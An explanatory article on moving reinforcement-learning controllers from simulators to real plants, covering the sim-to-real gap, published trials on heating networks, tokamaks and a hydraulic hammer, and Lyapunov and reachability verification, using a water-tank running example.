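# Moving learned controllers from simulation to real plants: guarantees, real-time correction and interpretable designs

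## What does it mean to move a learned controller from a simulator to a plant?

In control engineering, a plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a gas-processing unit, a heating network, an engine or a tank of water, together with its sensors and actuators. A controller reads the sensors and sets the actuators. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers from equations and tuned them on site. They can now also train a controller by running a learning algorithm on a computer simulation of the plant. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps measurements to control actions.

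Moving the policy to the plant means connecting that same rule to real sensors and actuators. No simulator reproduces a plant exactly, so the policy behaves differently on the plant than in simulation. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap, and the simulator errors that cause it are called model mismatch.

### Feedback and the conventional controllers

The basic unit of automation is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller computes a command from the measurement and a target value called the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out the command. In a closed loop, the plant's output influences the next command. Engineers call this feedback. An open-loop controller follows fixed settings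 regardless of the output, like a boiler on a timer.

A water tank is enough to show most of the ideas. Its base area is 2 m². Every 10 seconds the controller reads the level h, in metres, and commands an inflow u between 0 and 0.04 m³/s. Customers draw a demand d that varies between 0.01 and 0.03 m³/s. Ten seconds of net flow spread over 2 m² changes the level by 10/2 = 5 times the flow, so

next level = h + 5(u − d).

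The level should stay between 0.5 and 2.0 m.

The most common way to control such a tank is with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It takes the error, setpoint minus measurement, and adds up three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the accumulated past error, and one to the error's rate of change. The second term, called integral action, removes constant offsets. Suppose the setpoint is 1.2 m, demand is steady at 0.02 m³/s, and the controller has only a proportional term with a gain of 0.1. The controller commands the 0.02 m³/s that balances demand only when the error is 0.2 m, so the level settles at 1.0 m. An integral term would keep growing until the offset was gone. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers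 used PID.

Two other designs start from an explicit model. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) assumes linear dynamics and a cost that is quadratic in the deviations and the control effort. Solving this problem once gives a fixed table of gains K and the rule u = −Kx, where u is the command and x is the plant's state (its level, temperatures, speeds and so on). The basic version ignores hard limits, but model predictive control (MPC) accounts for them. At each step, MPC uses the model to predict the plant's behavior some way ahead, finds the lowest-cost sequence of commands that respects the limits, and applies the first command. It then repeats the calculation with a new measurement. In a comparison of several controllers, *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) ranked MPC with constraints first, but PID came close with three parameters to tune, so a learned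 controller has to beat a simple method that already performs fairly well.

### Training a policy by reward

Reinforcement learning treats control as repeated trial and scoring. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the plant as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ),

where x is the state, u the control action and d the uncertain part, which covers disturbances and unknown parameters. The tank fits this form with the level as its only state. Training looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost over a run. Much of the literature maximises a reward instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.

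The policy is usually a neural network. At each simulated step it outputs an action, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward, for instance a penalty that grows with the distance from the setpoint. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that led to higher total reward. Training is done in a simulator because it takes so many steps. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained each policy for 3 million simulated steps on a cart-pole, a standard laboratory machine. On the tank, at 10 seconds a step, that would take 347 days of operation, much of it spent trying bad actions.

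Engineers expect tracking without offset and a guarantee of closed-loop stability from a conventional control loop. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard formulations of reinforcement learning do not inherently provide either.

### Where the policy sits on an operating site

Industrial sites arrange their controllers in layers. In the distributed control systems that NIST describes, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to local controllers in the field, which drive the actuators and correct small deviations. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. A separate protection layer, the safety instrumented system, has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. It is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure there does not disable it. An independent protection function of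 this kind is called an interlock. On the tank, it might be a float switch that shuts the inlet valve when the level reaches a hard limit, whatever the controller commands.

A learned policy usually works either in the local loops or as a supervisory controller. In the local loops, according to Bloor and colleagues, many designs keep the PID controller and augment it, for example by tuning its gains. A supervisory policy chooses setpoints for the existing loops to follow. It acts more slowly, and the local loops absorb some of its errors, but they will also follow a bad setpoint. In both arrangements, the policy has no control over the interlocks.

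Official advice is cautious about either place. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, recommends limiting active AI control of equipment without a human in the loop and keeping a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. The uses it lists for the plant floor are mostly prediction and anomaly detection.

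### Where the mismatch comes from

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) gives the best catalogue of mismatches between simulators and real systems. It covers dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design, and most of the mismatches it lists have a counterpart on a plant.

| Source | What is wrong in the simulator | What it could be on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters | The equation is right but a number in it is off | The area is 2.2 m², so the factor is about 4.5 and not 5 |
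| Missing dynamics | The equation lacks a mechanism | A leak that grows with the level |
| Delay | Measurements and commands take effect at once | New inflow arrives one step after the command |
| Sensor error | Readings are exact, or carry only simple random noise | The gauge reads 5 cm too high |
| Actuator limits | Commands take full effect immediately | The valve needs 20 seconds to open |
| Wear and changed equipment | The plant stays as it was on the day of modelling | A replacement pump delivers 10% less |

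Some of the mismatch is in software. Aljalbout and colleagues note that commercial actuators contain filters, rate limits and protective logic that vendors restrict access to, and that simulators often lack safety mechanisms common on real machines. A policy may therefore first encounter these on the hardware. A supervisory policy on a plant has the same problem with every local control loop beneath it that the simulator omits.

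The mismatch between simulator and plant also changes over time. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) estimates that half of the PID loops in a typical plant degrade in performance within six months. The figure is old and rough, but it suggests how quickly a simulator calibrated at handover can go out of date.

How much a simulator error matters depends on the policy. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected total reward of policy π in each environment. A policy that tolerates the simulator's errors can transfer well even if the simulator is crude. A small performance gap doesn't prove that a policy is good, since a policy that does equally badly in both environments has a gap of zero. Training can make transfer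 worse because it reinforces whatever scores well in simulation, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. For example, if a simulated valve never wears out, the policy can slam it open and shut without losing any reward for wear.

*Physical AI* (2026) recommends finding the cause of a gap between simulation and hardware by replaying the same command sequences in both and comparing the responses. A late command calls for recalibrating the interface, while a physical effect missing from the simulation calls for a better model.

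### Domain randomisation and the cart-pole

Engineers can rarely remove all the mismatch, so they also train the policy to handle it. In domain randomisation, they train the policy on a distribution of simulators. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) lists friction, payload, delays and actuator properties among the quantities that developers vary. For the tank, each training run might draw the area at random from 1.8 to 2.2 m². Training maximises the average of J(π, ξ) over the chosen distribution of the drawn parameters ξ. A good average can hide poor performance at some values of ξ, and varying the parameters does not add a mechanism that every simulator omits.

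Xu and Tran show both the failure and the repair on real equipment. A motor drives their cart along a short track with up to 10 volts in either direction, and a pendulum is hinged to the cart. One policy swings the hanging pendulum up, and a second balances it upright. The balancing policy transferred to the hardware without any randomisation and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. The first swing-up policy also worked in simulation, but on the hardware it drove the voltage from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds. The cart slipped and its plastic wheel broke, ending the experiment after about two seconds. When Xu and Tran added moderate noise to the simulation, the same violent switching appeared, which supports their guess that noise and model mismatch were to blame.

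They added a low-pass filter to smooth the commands, both in training and in the laboratory. They also used domain randomisation to vary the physical parameters, and a curriculum to widen the range of variation gradually over the early training runs. To decide which parameters to vary, they ran a sensitivity analysis on 10,000 sampled parameter sets, calculating how strongly each parameter affects the uncontrolled machine. They chose three motor constants with low to moderate influence rather than the most influential parameters, because the balancing policy had already shown that the nominal model was close to the real machine and they wanted to preserve the model's dynamics.

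The policy trained with those three constants varied by ±5% reached the upright region in all 100 simulated runs at the severest disturbance level. Policies trained with the same kind of curriculum, but with either four or all physical parameters varied by ±10%, did so in 88 of 100 runs. Policies trained without randomisation did so in 82 or 83. On the hardware, only the ±5% policy worked. It typically took 15 to 40 seconds to bring the pendulum from hanging to stably upright, although in simulation it came near upright in about two seconds.

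Randomising too broadly failed in the laboratory, just as not randomising did. The exact reason is unclear because the number of parameters, the width of the ranges and the length of the curriculum varied across the cases, and Xu and Tran call their campaign limited. There is firmer evidence that success in simulation was a poor guide to success on the machine, where a policy that had succeeded in more than 80 of 100 simulated runs could fail completely.

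### Safe sets and invariant sets

A guarantee needs a precise definition of "safe". The safe set contains the states in which the plant breaks no safety limit. For the tank, it is every level from 0.5 to 2.0 m. A plant that is in the safe set now may be outside it in ten seconds. To ensure that it stays safe, engineers look for an invariant set. From every state in an invariant set, at least one permitted action keeps the plant inside the set for any disturbance within the stated range.

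If the model is exact, the tank's safe set is invariant, and the proof takes three cases.

- Between 0.65 and 1.85 m any permitted inflow will do. The fastest possible rise is 5(0.04 − 0.01) = 0.15 m per step and the fastest fall is 5(0 − 0.03) = −0.15 m, so the next level lies between 0.5 and 2.0 m.
- Below 0.65 m, command 0.03 m³/s. Demand never exceeds that, so the level cannot fall, and it rises by at most 0.1 m.
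- Above 1.85 m, command 0.01 m³/s. Demand is never lower than that, so the level cannot rise, and it falls by at most 0.1 m.

Every safe level therefore has a safe action, and applying the same argument at each step shows that the tank can stay safe indefinitely. This requires a large enough pump. If the maximum inflow were 0.02 m³/s, a sustained demand of 0.03 m³/s would drain the tank from any starting level, and no controller could prevent it.

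Invariance shows that a safe action exists, but not that a learned policy will choose it. Ensuring safety requires checking the policy's own actions or adding a safety filter, a runtime component that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

### Three forms of guarantee

A claim that a learned controller is safe usually takes one of three forms, each of which depends on a different assumption about the plant.

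The strictest guarantee rules out violations from every starting state in a set, without using probabilities. An example is "From any starting level between 0.5 and 2.0 m, this controller never lets the level leave that range." This guarantee needs bounds on the plant's behaviour that always hold, so that the real next level is always one the model allows. For the tank, the model must use either the exact equation or one with a stated margin of error, and demand must always stay between 0.01 and 0.03 m³/s.

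A statistical guarantee bounds the violation probability at a stated confidence, such as "With 99% confidence, fewer than one day-long run in a hundred takes the level outside 0.5 to 2.0 m." One in a hundred is the bound on the controller's violation rate, and 99% confidence means that the test would produce a false certificate at most 1% of the time. The guarantee doesn't require an equation for the plant, but the standard version requires test runs drawn independently from the same distribution as future runs. Simulator runs meet that condition only to the extent that the simulator matches the plant.

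A bound can cover a whole run or a single time step, and Bloor and colleagues state theirs for each step. A day on the tank has 8,640 steps, so an allowance of 0.1% per step permits an average of about 8.6 bad steps a day.

The weakest form limits an expected value, for example "On average, the level spends no more than one minute a day outside 0.5 to 2.0 m." It needs a model or data whose probabilities for demand, noise and plant behaviour are accurate enough to get the average right. Ninety-nine perfect days followed by one with 100 minutes of overflow would satisfy it. Much of the research on reinforcement learning with constraints aims at this form because it suits the training algorithms, but Bloor and colleagues remark that it is typically insufficient for most engineering systems. A very tight limit on the average also limits the chance of any violation. If the expected number of bad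 steps per day is at most 0.01, then the chance of a day with any bad step is at most 1%.

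## How well have simulator-trained controllers worked on real plants?

Learned controllers have run real equipment in trials lasting from half a second to two months, with mixed results. Such trials are still unusual. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, note that most studies in their field test controllers only in simulation.

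The table lists eight trials by research groups. Five took place at TCV and DIII-D, two tokamaks (ring-shaped machines that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields). In "A against B", A is the learned policy being tested.

| Plant and task | Time on the plant | Compared with | In simulation | On the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating network, Darmstadt (2026) | 3 days | Rule-based controller | Cost 7.2 against 8.8 ct/kWh | Cost 8.6 against 8.3 ct/kWh |
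| TCV, holding a plasma shape (2023) | 1 second | Learned policy with a looser reward | Error 0.178 against 0.350 cm | Error 0.863 against 0.698 cm |
| TCV, bringing two X-points together (2023) | 0.58 seconds, then loss of control | Earlier learned policy | Error 0.27 against 3.46 cm | Error 1.74 against 3.66 cm |
| DIII-D, holding a plasma shape (2025) | 11 discharges | None | Tracking error not reported | Mean shape error mostly below 1.2 cm |
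| DIII-D, changing the plasma shape (2026) | 2 discharges | Incumbent controller, in a simulator only | Shape error 3.4–5.6 cm against 1.9–2.7 cm | Shape error 2.6–3.4 cm |
| DIII-D, plasma rotation (2026) | 1 discharge | None | Close tracking | Persistent offsets |
| Hydraulic hammer (2026) | Repeated positioning moves | Model predictive control | Policy trained on a model learned from 68 minutes of data | Position error below 12 cm |
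| Building cooling (2024) | 2 months | Best rule-based controller | Policy pre-trained on a simplified model | Temperature control 68% better, energy use no higher |

### The Darmstadt heating network

The heating network belongs to a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. It has two combined heat and power units that burn gas to make heat and electricity, a boiler that makes only heat, and a tank that stores heat. The conventional controller follows fixed rules. In principle, a learned policy could save money by running the power units when electricity is expensive and storing the heat for later.

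The policy worked as a supervisory controller. Every three minutes it picked one of three settings for each of the four devices, while the local control went on handling pumps, valves and temperatures. The engineers had calibrated the training simulator on plant data, and in a two-day check its totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Lademann and colleagues give these results:

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Policy, simulated | Rules, real | Policy, real |
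|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply temperature below target (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean running time of the power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18%. On the real plant, costs were about 4% higher than under the rules, and the supply temperature fell three times as far below target. The policy remained better only on CO₂, by about 1%.

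The cost result is weak evidence because the simulated figures cover 90 days and the real ones only three. The two controllers also started their real runs from different initial states, which could account for a difference of 0.3 ct/kWh. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. If anything, the figures overstate how well the policy performed, because they include any periods when the storage temperature left its limits and a fallback returned control to the rules.

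The simulator was probably part of the problem. Several parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted range during calibration, which Lademann and colleagues read as a sign of remaining model mismatch or measurement error. But the policy also had faults that appeared in simulation as well as on the real plant. It kept the storage active all the time, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never ran the second power unit. This kept the network stable but made no use of changing electricity prices. A more accurate simulator would not have fixed the causes Lademann and colleagues gave for this: the policy received no forecasts, the reward may have been poorly weighted for long-term savings, and the discount factor gave later rewards too little weight.

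### Plasma shape at TCV

At the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, a learned policy first controlled the plasma's shape in experiments published in 2022. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues tried to make such policies more accurate. Their policies read 92 magnetic measurements and set the voltages of 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second.

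The simplest task was to hold a plasma still. TCV's standard system formed the plasma and handed control to the policy after 0.45 seconds. The policy then had to keep the plasma's boundary on target for one second. The team compared an older policy, a policy from an updated training system, and a third that added reward shaping, which means redesigning the reward to steer what the policy learns. Here they made the reward stricter by halving the error at which it dropped to a tenth of its maximum and giving the full reward only for zero error.

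| Policy | Simulated error (cm) | Real error (cm) | Difference (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older policy | 0.688 | 1.209 | 0.521 |
| Updated training | 0.350 | 0.698 | 0.348 |
| Updated training with stricter reward | 0.178 | 0.863 | 0.685 |

The updated training roughly halved the simulated error and cut the real error by 42%. The stricter reward halved the simulated error again, but the real error rose by 24%.

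Each policy was tested in only one discharge, so chance could have reversed the order of the last two. Tracey and colleagues offer another explanation, that the policy with the stricter reward may have been less tolerant of the plasma's electrical resistivity, which in the third discharge was near the edge of the range used in training. The error started small and grew during the discharge, as it would if the effects of the wrong resistivity built up in the coil currents.

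Reward shaping did better on a harder task, in which the policy had to bring two X-points (places where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself) close together. Shaping cut the simulated position error from 3.46 to 0.27 cm. The real error also fell substantially, from 3.66 to 1.74 cm, but by much less than in simulation. In the real run with shaping, vertical oscillations grew until the plasma was lost 0.58 seconds after the handover. The real error for that run covers only the time before the loss, so it leaves out the worst part of the run.

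### Why a better simulated score can mean a worse plant result

Training acts only on the simulated error. At TCV, the stricter reward lowered that error by 0.172 cm, but the gap between simulated and real error grew by 0.337 cm, so the real error rose by 0.165 cm.

The difference can grow because training also rewards behaviour that works only in the simulator, as the water tank from the previous section shows. Suppose demand is steady at 0.02 m³/s, the setpoint is 1.2 m and the level is 5 cm too low. One policy commands enough inflow to correct the whole error in one step, while a gentler policy corrects half the remaining error at each step. In a simulator with no delay, the first policy reaches the setpoint in 10 seconds and the second takes 30 seconds to get within 1 cm, so training would favour the first.

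Now suppose that on the real tank, new inflow arrives one step after the command. If e is the error in centimetres, the first policy produces

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − eₜ₋₁,

because each change in level is the correction calculated one step earlier. If inflow and demand were balanced beforehand, the error runs −5, −5, 0, 5, 5, 0, −5 and so on. The policy keeps adding water for an error that the previous command is already correcting, so the level swings 5 cm either side of the setpoint forever. The gentler policy follows eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − ½eₜ₋₁. It overshoots by about 1 cm, is within 1 cm of the setpoint after a minute and then settles.

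The policy that scores better in simulation therefore performs worse on the plant. If the simulator had included the delay, training would have ranked the gentler policy higher. Domain randomisation over a range of delays would have done the same, as long as the range was wide enough and the bad cases had enough weight in the average.

A simulated score is most useful while a policy's errors are much larger than the simulator's own. Once they are not, further gains in the score may come from fitting the simulator's mistakes. Tracey and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that closing the gap between simulation and hardware now matters more than further progress in simulation.

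### Magnetic control at DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested the first learned magnetic controllers on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They replaced the machine's standard shape control with a neural network that reads the magnetic sensors directly. In their first session, the network kept the plasma centred for longer than any of its training runs had lasted, but the plasma's outer boundary moved much closer to the vessel wall. The plasma expanded because heating had raised its pressure above that of the reference discharge and the network was driving 15% less total current through the shaping coils.

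The simulator left out the external heating, so every simulated plasma cooled down during the run. For the second session, the team trained new controllers with measured temperature and density profiles, which were scaled by a different factor in each run and then held constant. Unlike the first controllers' errors, the new controllers' errors did not grow with plasma pressure. Over 11 discharges with the same target, one of the new controllers kept the average deviation of the plasma boundary below 1.2 cm in most cases.

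This evidence is confounded because the sensors and the reference discharges also changed between the sessions. Still, it makes sense that the plant result improved when the simulator covered a condition it had previously missed. The remaining errors also seem to come from the simulator. The X-point was usually within 0.4 cm of its target horizontally but about 4 cm off vertically. Its position is affected by the current at the plasma's edge, which Subbotin and colleagues had not controlled during training. They took these measurements in the last 100 milliseconds of each run, so the figures describe settled operation and exclude the handover. They report no comparison with the standard controller.

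In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) then developed a policy that follows changing shape targets and works with some sensors missing. In each training run they switched off a random 30% or so of the magnetic sensors, about the same share as on DIII-D, where 33 of 114 were out of use. They tested the policy in the training simulator, in a second simulator and in two discharges on the real machine.

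The shape error on the machine (2.58 to 3.41 cm) was lower than in either simulator for all three targets, but the X-point error was higher. For one target, the X-point error was 6.91 cm on the machine, compared with 1.03 cm in the training simulator and 2.76 cm in the second. The plasma kept its intended type of boundary throughout, so the policy did not lose control despite this error.

Sorokin and colleagues suspect that the raw magnetic readings have a constant offset. DIII-D's existing controller first uses the readings to reconstruct the plasma's boundary, with software that they say is calibrated to compensate for the offset. If they are right, the learned policy lost that correction by skipping the reconstruction.

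They compared the policy with the incumbent controller only in the second simulator, where the incumbent had the lower shape error for every target (for example, 1.87 cm against 4.50 cm), although engineers had tuned it for that operating point. The argument for the learned policy is that it tolerates missing sensors. The published comparison doesn't show that it controls the plasma more accurately when all the sensors work.

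### Simulators learned from data

An alternative to a physics-based simulator is one learned from the plant's own records. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) took this approach at the DIII-D tokamak in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*. They wanted to control how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its centre, and they considered the available physics simulators too inaccurate for this. They trained 25 neural-network models on about 18,000 past discharges, then trained policies on those models. Each training run used one model, chosen at random, so that a policy could not rely on the errors of a single one. They compared 13 learning methods on the models and chose the policy with the lowest tracking error to run on the tokamak.

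The policy was tested in one real discharge. It adjusted the heating beams and the gas supply in sensible directions when the target changed, but the rotation stayed offset from the target. The rotation also jumped near the plasma's core, which the team could not explain. When they repeated the experiment on the learned models, the policy tracked the same pattern of targets well.

Sonker and colleagues attribute this mainly to a difference in measurement. The models learned from smooth rotation profiles that software had reconstructed after each discharge, whereas the policy in operation received much noisier real-time estimates. The team had tried training a model on the real-time estimates, but they were too noisy for it to learn well. The models also omitted actuator delays, and the records covered more than a decade of upgrades to the machine. Learning from plant data avoids the errors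 of a physics model, but the data can come from different sensors than the controller uses or from an older version of the plant.

A hydraulic machine gave a better result with far less data. In *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints*, Leiva, Canales and colleagues (2026) automated a small excavator arm carrying a rock-breaking hammer. They learned a model of the arm from 68 minutes of remote-controlled operation and used the model to train a policy. Without further adjustment, the best policy consistently brought the real hammer to within 12 cm and 0.08 radians (about 5 degrees) of its target. The team considers this accurate enough to break rocks with the hammer's chisel, which is 4 cm across.

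Hydraulic arms respond late to commands, as the tank did in the example above. An arm may still be about to respond to an earlier command, so its current position is not enough to predict its next one. Missing pressure measurements make prediction harder. Leiva and colleagues therefore gave their model a history of recent commands and joint angles. Similarly, if the tank's policy also receives its last command, it can calculate the level that command will produce and correct only the error that will remain. The tank then reaches the setpoint in 20 seconds and stays there.

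The hammer also had an advantage over the rotation controller because its model learned from the machine's own joint sensors rather than from reconstructions made afterwards. That may explain more of the difference than the amount of data does. Positioning an arm is also a simpler task, and the excavator was a stand-in for the larger machines used in mines.

### The building and the process plants

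The strongest favourable result from a research group comes from a building trial. In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) tested a learned policy over a two-month cooling season. It improved indoor temperature control by 68% compared with the best-performing rule-based controller, without increasing energy use.

Silvestri and colleagues pre-trained a policy for a building that heats and cools its rooms through its own structure. Such systems typically use water pipes set in concrete floors and respond slowly, so a controller has to act well before a room gets too warm, which simple rules do poorly. The policy did well on the real equipment after pre-training on a simplified model of the building, so a policy doesn't always need a detailed simulator.

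The rules were also a strong baseline. However, the comparison covers only one building and one season, and the 68% is relative to how well the rules did there. The results may differ from Darmstadt's because the tasks differ. Lademann and colleagues regard building climate control as less complex than controlling an industrial energy system, where the controller must coordinate several heat sources, storage and electricity sales.

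The deployments closest to ordinary industrial production come from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems. In 2022 it reported a 35-day run of a learned controller at a chemical production plant, a more serious test of endurance than three days in a research factory. It has since deployed the technology at Fadhili, a gas plant owned by Saudi Aramco.

The savings at these plants are self-reported by companies with a commercial interest in the result. A plant may also use less steam for reasons other than the controller, such as easier feed, warmer weather or lower output that month. To judge the controller's contribution, an outsider would need to know which period or controller the company used as a baseline and how it corrected for those conditions. The deployments are better evidence that operators will let a learned controller run on a production site than of how much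 it saves.

### What these trials can show

The trials show that policies trained on a simulator or a learned model can control real plants, including plasmas that a bad controller loses in a fraction of a second. The trials are much weaker evidence that such policies outperform conventional controllers. Only the Darmstadt and building studies published figures comparing a learned policy with a conventional rule-based controller on the real plant. The learned policy did worse on most measures in one study and better in the other.

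These results provide little evidence about rare failures because there were so few runs. If 11 independent discharges all went well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Many of the results above come from a single run, so we can't use them to estimate how much performance varies between runs.

Short trials also miss slow changes. At Darmstadt, the training runs lasted seven days to include the weekly pattern of demand, but the real trial lasted three. Even a two-month trial covers only part of a year's weather and little wear on the equipment.

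The published results are probably better than those of a typical attempt. Leiva and colleagues give the accuracy of their best policy, companies choose which deployments to announce, and any failed trials that nobody wrote up are missing. This bias has limits, since several of the research groups published results unfavourable to their own controllers.

Hardly any of the policies worked alone, so good results should be credited to the policies and their safeguards together. At Darmstadt, the local control and the rule-based fallback stayed in place for all three days. At TCV, the standard system created each plasma before the policy took over. At DIII-D, a separate fast loop for vertical stability could run alongside the learned controller, although in one discharge the team switched it off without any loss of control quality.

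## What does a proof on a model say about the real plant?

Unlike a handful of trials, a proof can cover every state in a region, including states the plant rarely reaches. But the proof is about equations, so it applies to the plant only if the plant behaves as those equations allow.

Engineers mainly use two kinds of proof for learned controllers. A Lyapunov function shows that the plant keeps moving towards its target. Reachability analysis computes an outer limit on the states the plant can reach within a given time.

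### Lyapunov functions

A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom, and we can know this without calculating its path. A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like quantity of this kind for a controlled plant. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for a plant that moves in steps. If x* is the target state and g(x) is the state that follows x under the controller, then

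- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state;
- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every state except x*.

In continuous time, the second condition becomes a negative rate of change, ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, where f(x) is the velocity of the state.

The water tank gives a one-dimensional example. Let e be the level minus the setpoint of 1.2 m, and let demand be steady at 0.02 m³/s. The gentle policy, which corrects half the error at each step, commands u = 0.02 − 0.1e. The error then follows

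eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + 5(0.02 − 0.1eₜ − 0.02) = ½eₜ.

With V = e², where e is the error in the level, each step cuts V to a quarter of its value if the error is at most 20 cm. Above 20 cm, the pump is at its limit and the level moves 10 cm per step towards the setpoint, so V still falls.

The proof also needs a region that the plant cannot leave. Engineers usually take all states with V below some constant c, where c is small enough that the set lies inside the region where V decreases. Since V only falls there, a plant that starts in this set stays in it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) sets c below the lowest value of V among the states just outside that region that the plant could reach in one step. The tank's safe range extends 70 cm below the setpoint and 80 cm above it, so the largest such set for this V runs from 0.5 to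 1.9 m. Levels between 1.9 and 2.0 m are also safe, but they are outside this set.

The policy that corrects the whole error in one step has an ideal certificate on the model, because V drops to zero immediately. But if new inflow arrives one step late, the level swings 5 cm either side of the setpoint forever, as the previous section showed. The proof is correct, but it assumes a tank without a delay.

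Other simulator errors do no harm. If the tank's area is 2.2 m² instead of 2 m², the gentle policy leaves 55% of the control error after each step rather than the 50% the model predicts. V still falls, as it would for any area above 0.5 m². Whether a proof's conclusion holds on the real plant therefore depends on the kind of simulator error as well as its size.

### Checking a condition at every state

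For a neural-network policy, engineers often train a second network to serve as V. Training can make V satisfy the conditions at thousands of sampled states, but *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this does not guarantee that they hold between the samples. A verifier therefore has to check the whole region. If it finds a state that breaks a condition, the training program adds that state to its data and trains V again.

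The method uses networks built from ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into regions with flat sides, and V is linear within each region. Checking that V is positive throughout a region therefore only requires checking its corners. The slope of V is also constant within each region, so the plant's dynamics are the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition.

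In one example, a candidate V with eight neurons divided a two-state system into 16 regions and violated a condition in ten of them. The system was stable, and only the candidate was wrong. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that a controller is bad.

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that this checking problem is co-NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm for it grows exponentially in the worst case. Engineers can make practical cases easier to check by training the networks with verification in mind. Li and colleagues report that a model of a two-dimensional quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) was five times faster to verify when its training included the verifier's bounds than when it was trained on counterexamples.

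### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states at once. It starts with a box of possible initial states, such as every level from 1.1 to 1.3 m, and computes a box that contains every state the plant could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new box. If no box contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the box may include states that the plant can't reach. Exact sets would avoid this problem, but *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that computing them is intractable for nonlinear systems with neural controllers.

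To bound the controller's command, the software passes bounds through the network layer by layer. A layer's weighted sums are linear, so linear bounds pass through them exactly, with upper and lower bounds trading places wherever a weight is negative. The ReLU neurons cause the looseness. If a neuron's input x lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ negative and u positive, its output has a bend at zero. The software encloses the bend between two straight lines:

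αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α from 0 to 1.

Suppose a network with two neurons computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, for x between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives a total between 0 and 2, although the true maximum is 1. The straight-line bounds are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When they are added, the x cancels, leaving an upper bound of exactly 1. This bound is tighter because it uses the fact that both neurons depend on the same x, which is lost when the ranges are added separately.

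When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the box and bounds each piece separately. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of states. Halving every side of a box gives 16 pieces with four states and 4,096 with twelve. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) identifies this growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, as a weakness of reachability analysis in general.

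Bounds also loosen from one step to the next. When the gentle tank policy starts with an error between −10 and 10 cm, it commands an inflow between 0.01 and 0.03 m³/s, which can move the level by up to 5 cm either way. If the software treats the error and the inflow as unrelated, it has to allow for a high level combined with a high inflow, and the computed range grows to ±15 cm. In reality, the policy always commands a low inflow when the level is high, and the error shrinks to at most 5 cm. By the seventh step, the computed range reaches ±72.5 cm and extends below the safe limit, while the true error is under 1 mm.

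Boxes add another kind of looseness, called wrapping. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box 1.4 times as wide to enclose it. If the plant's motion turns the set again at the next step, the box must grow again. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that such over-approximation errors often spoiled early analyses of neural controllers. Newer tools track relationships between variables across several steps, which gives tighter sets but takes longer.

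### What verifiers can handle

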